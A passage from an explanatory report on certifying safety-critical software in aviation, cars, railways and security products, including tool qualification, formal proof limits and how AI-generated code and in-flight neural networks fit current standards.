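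Some requirements don't trace to any higher-level requirement. For example, the cap in the sensor function's truth model came from the limits of 32-bit integers, not from anything the aircraft needed. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and developers must pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. They might know that the lowest reading means a broken wire and should trigger an alarm.

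Developers also have to show that the software does not run out of time or memory. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, a page from a company that sells analysis tools, says that the objectives for source code explicitly include worst-case running time and stack use. The limits that a sound analysis guarantees can be very cautious. For seL4, the analysis guaranteed a response to an interrupt within 481 microseconds, while the longest delay the team observed was 95 microseconds, so a system designer who relies on the guarantee must plan for about five times the observed delay.

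Tests on the real computer remain compulsory because a proof relies on a model of the hardware. The seL4 proof, for example, assumed that the start-up code, hand-written assembly code, cache management and processor were correct. An AI system can write many of these tests, but somebody still has to run them on the right equipment and explain any unexpected results.

### Railways, cars and security products

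The car industry treats tools similarly. Its safety standard, ISO 26262, requires developers to consider whether a tool's mistake could affect safety and how likely the rest of the process is to catch it. If the process is very likely to catch it, the tool needs no qualification. Rapita Systems advises customers that both ISO 26262 and the aviation standard require evidence when a tool replaces manual work and nobody reviews its output. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification for its more demanding safety levels but does not require it.

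The railway industry has been more enthusiastic about proof. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software that EN 50716 replaced in 2023, "highly recommended" formal proof at its two most demanding levels. Its strictest tool requirements applied to tools whose output could end up in the running software, which would include an AI code generator. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* says that DO-330 may also be used outside aviation, so one set of evidence about a checker might serve several industries.

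Common Criteria certifies security products at seven levels, with more formal work required towards the top. Even the seventh level does not require a formal proof that connects the code to the design. Klein and colleagues describe a commercial kernel, INTEGRITY-178B, that was evaluated at the sixth level. Its proof of separation applies to a detailed, manually written model, and a careful but informal argument links that model to the code. Buyers should therefore check what was proved, even for a product with a high-level certificate.

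### AI-written code and AI that runs in flight

DO-178C dates from 2011, long before language models could write useful programs. A company that wants to leave its AI generator unqualified should explain the argument in its certification plan and get the certifier's agreement before it writes much code. In its guide, the FAA already expects plans to discuss any code generator and the work needed to qualify it.

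Certifying a program written by an AI system is a different problem from certifying a neural network that makes decisions in flight, such as the ones developed for ACAS Xu. The finished program contains no language model, and developers can examine it line by line. A neural network's behaviour depends on learned weights, and developers can learn little about it from measures such as MC/DC.

NASA's handbook for software engineers deals mainly with AI that remains part of the system. *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* recommends that projects keep AI out of safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. It also states that there is not yet a provable way to certify machine learning for safety-critical roles. For generated code, the handbook refers to SWE-146, a separate requirement on automatically generated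 source code. But its AI guidance also covers agents that act through tools, so a project that uses a coding agent should probably ask whether the recommendation applies to the agent too.

Vendors have started to offer products for this market. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, from November 2026, presents GNAT Foundry, which combines AI code generation with SPARK proofs and requirements. AdaCore claims that the product "proves every line", but a SPARK proof can establish anything from the absence of overflow to full correctness, so a customer would need to know which properties it proves. Ochem's example used existing code, and Ochem does not name a certified system that contains AI-written, formally proven code. Companies seldom publish their certification files, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether one is already in service.
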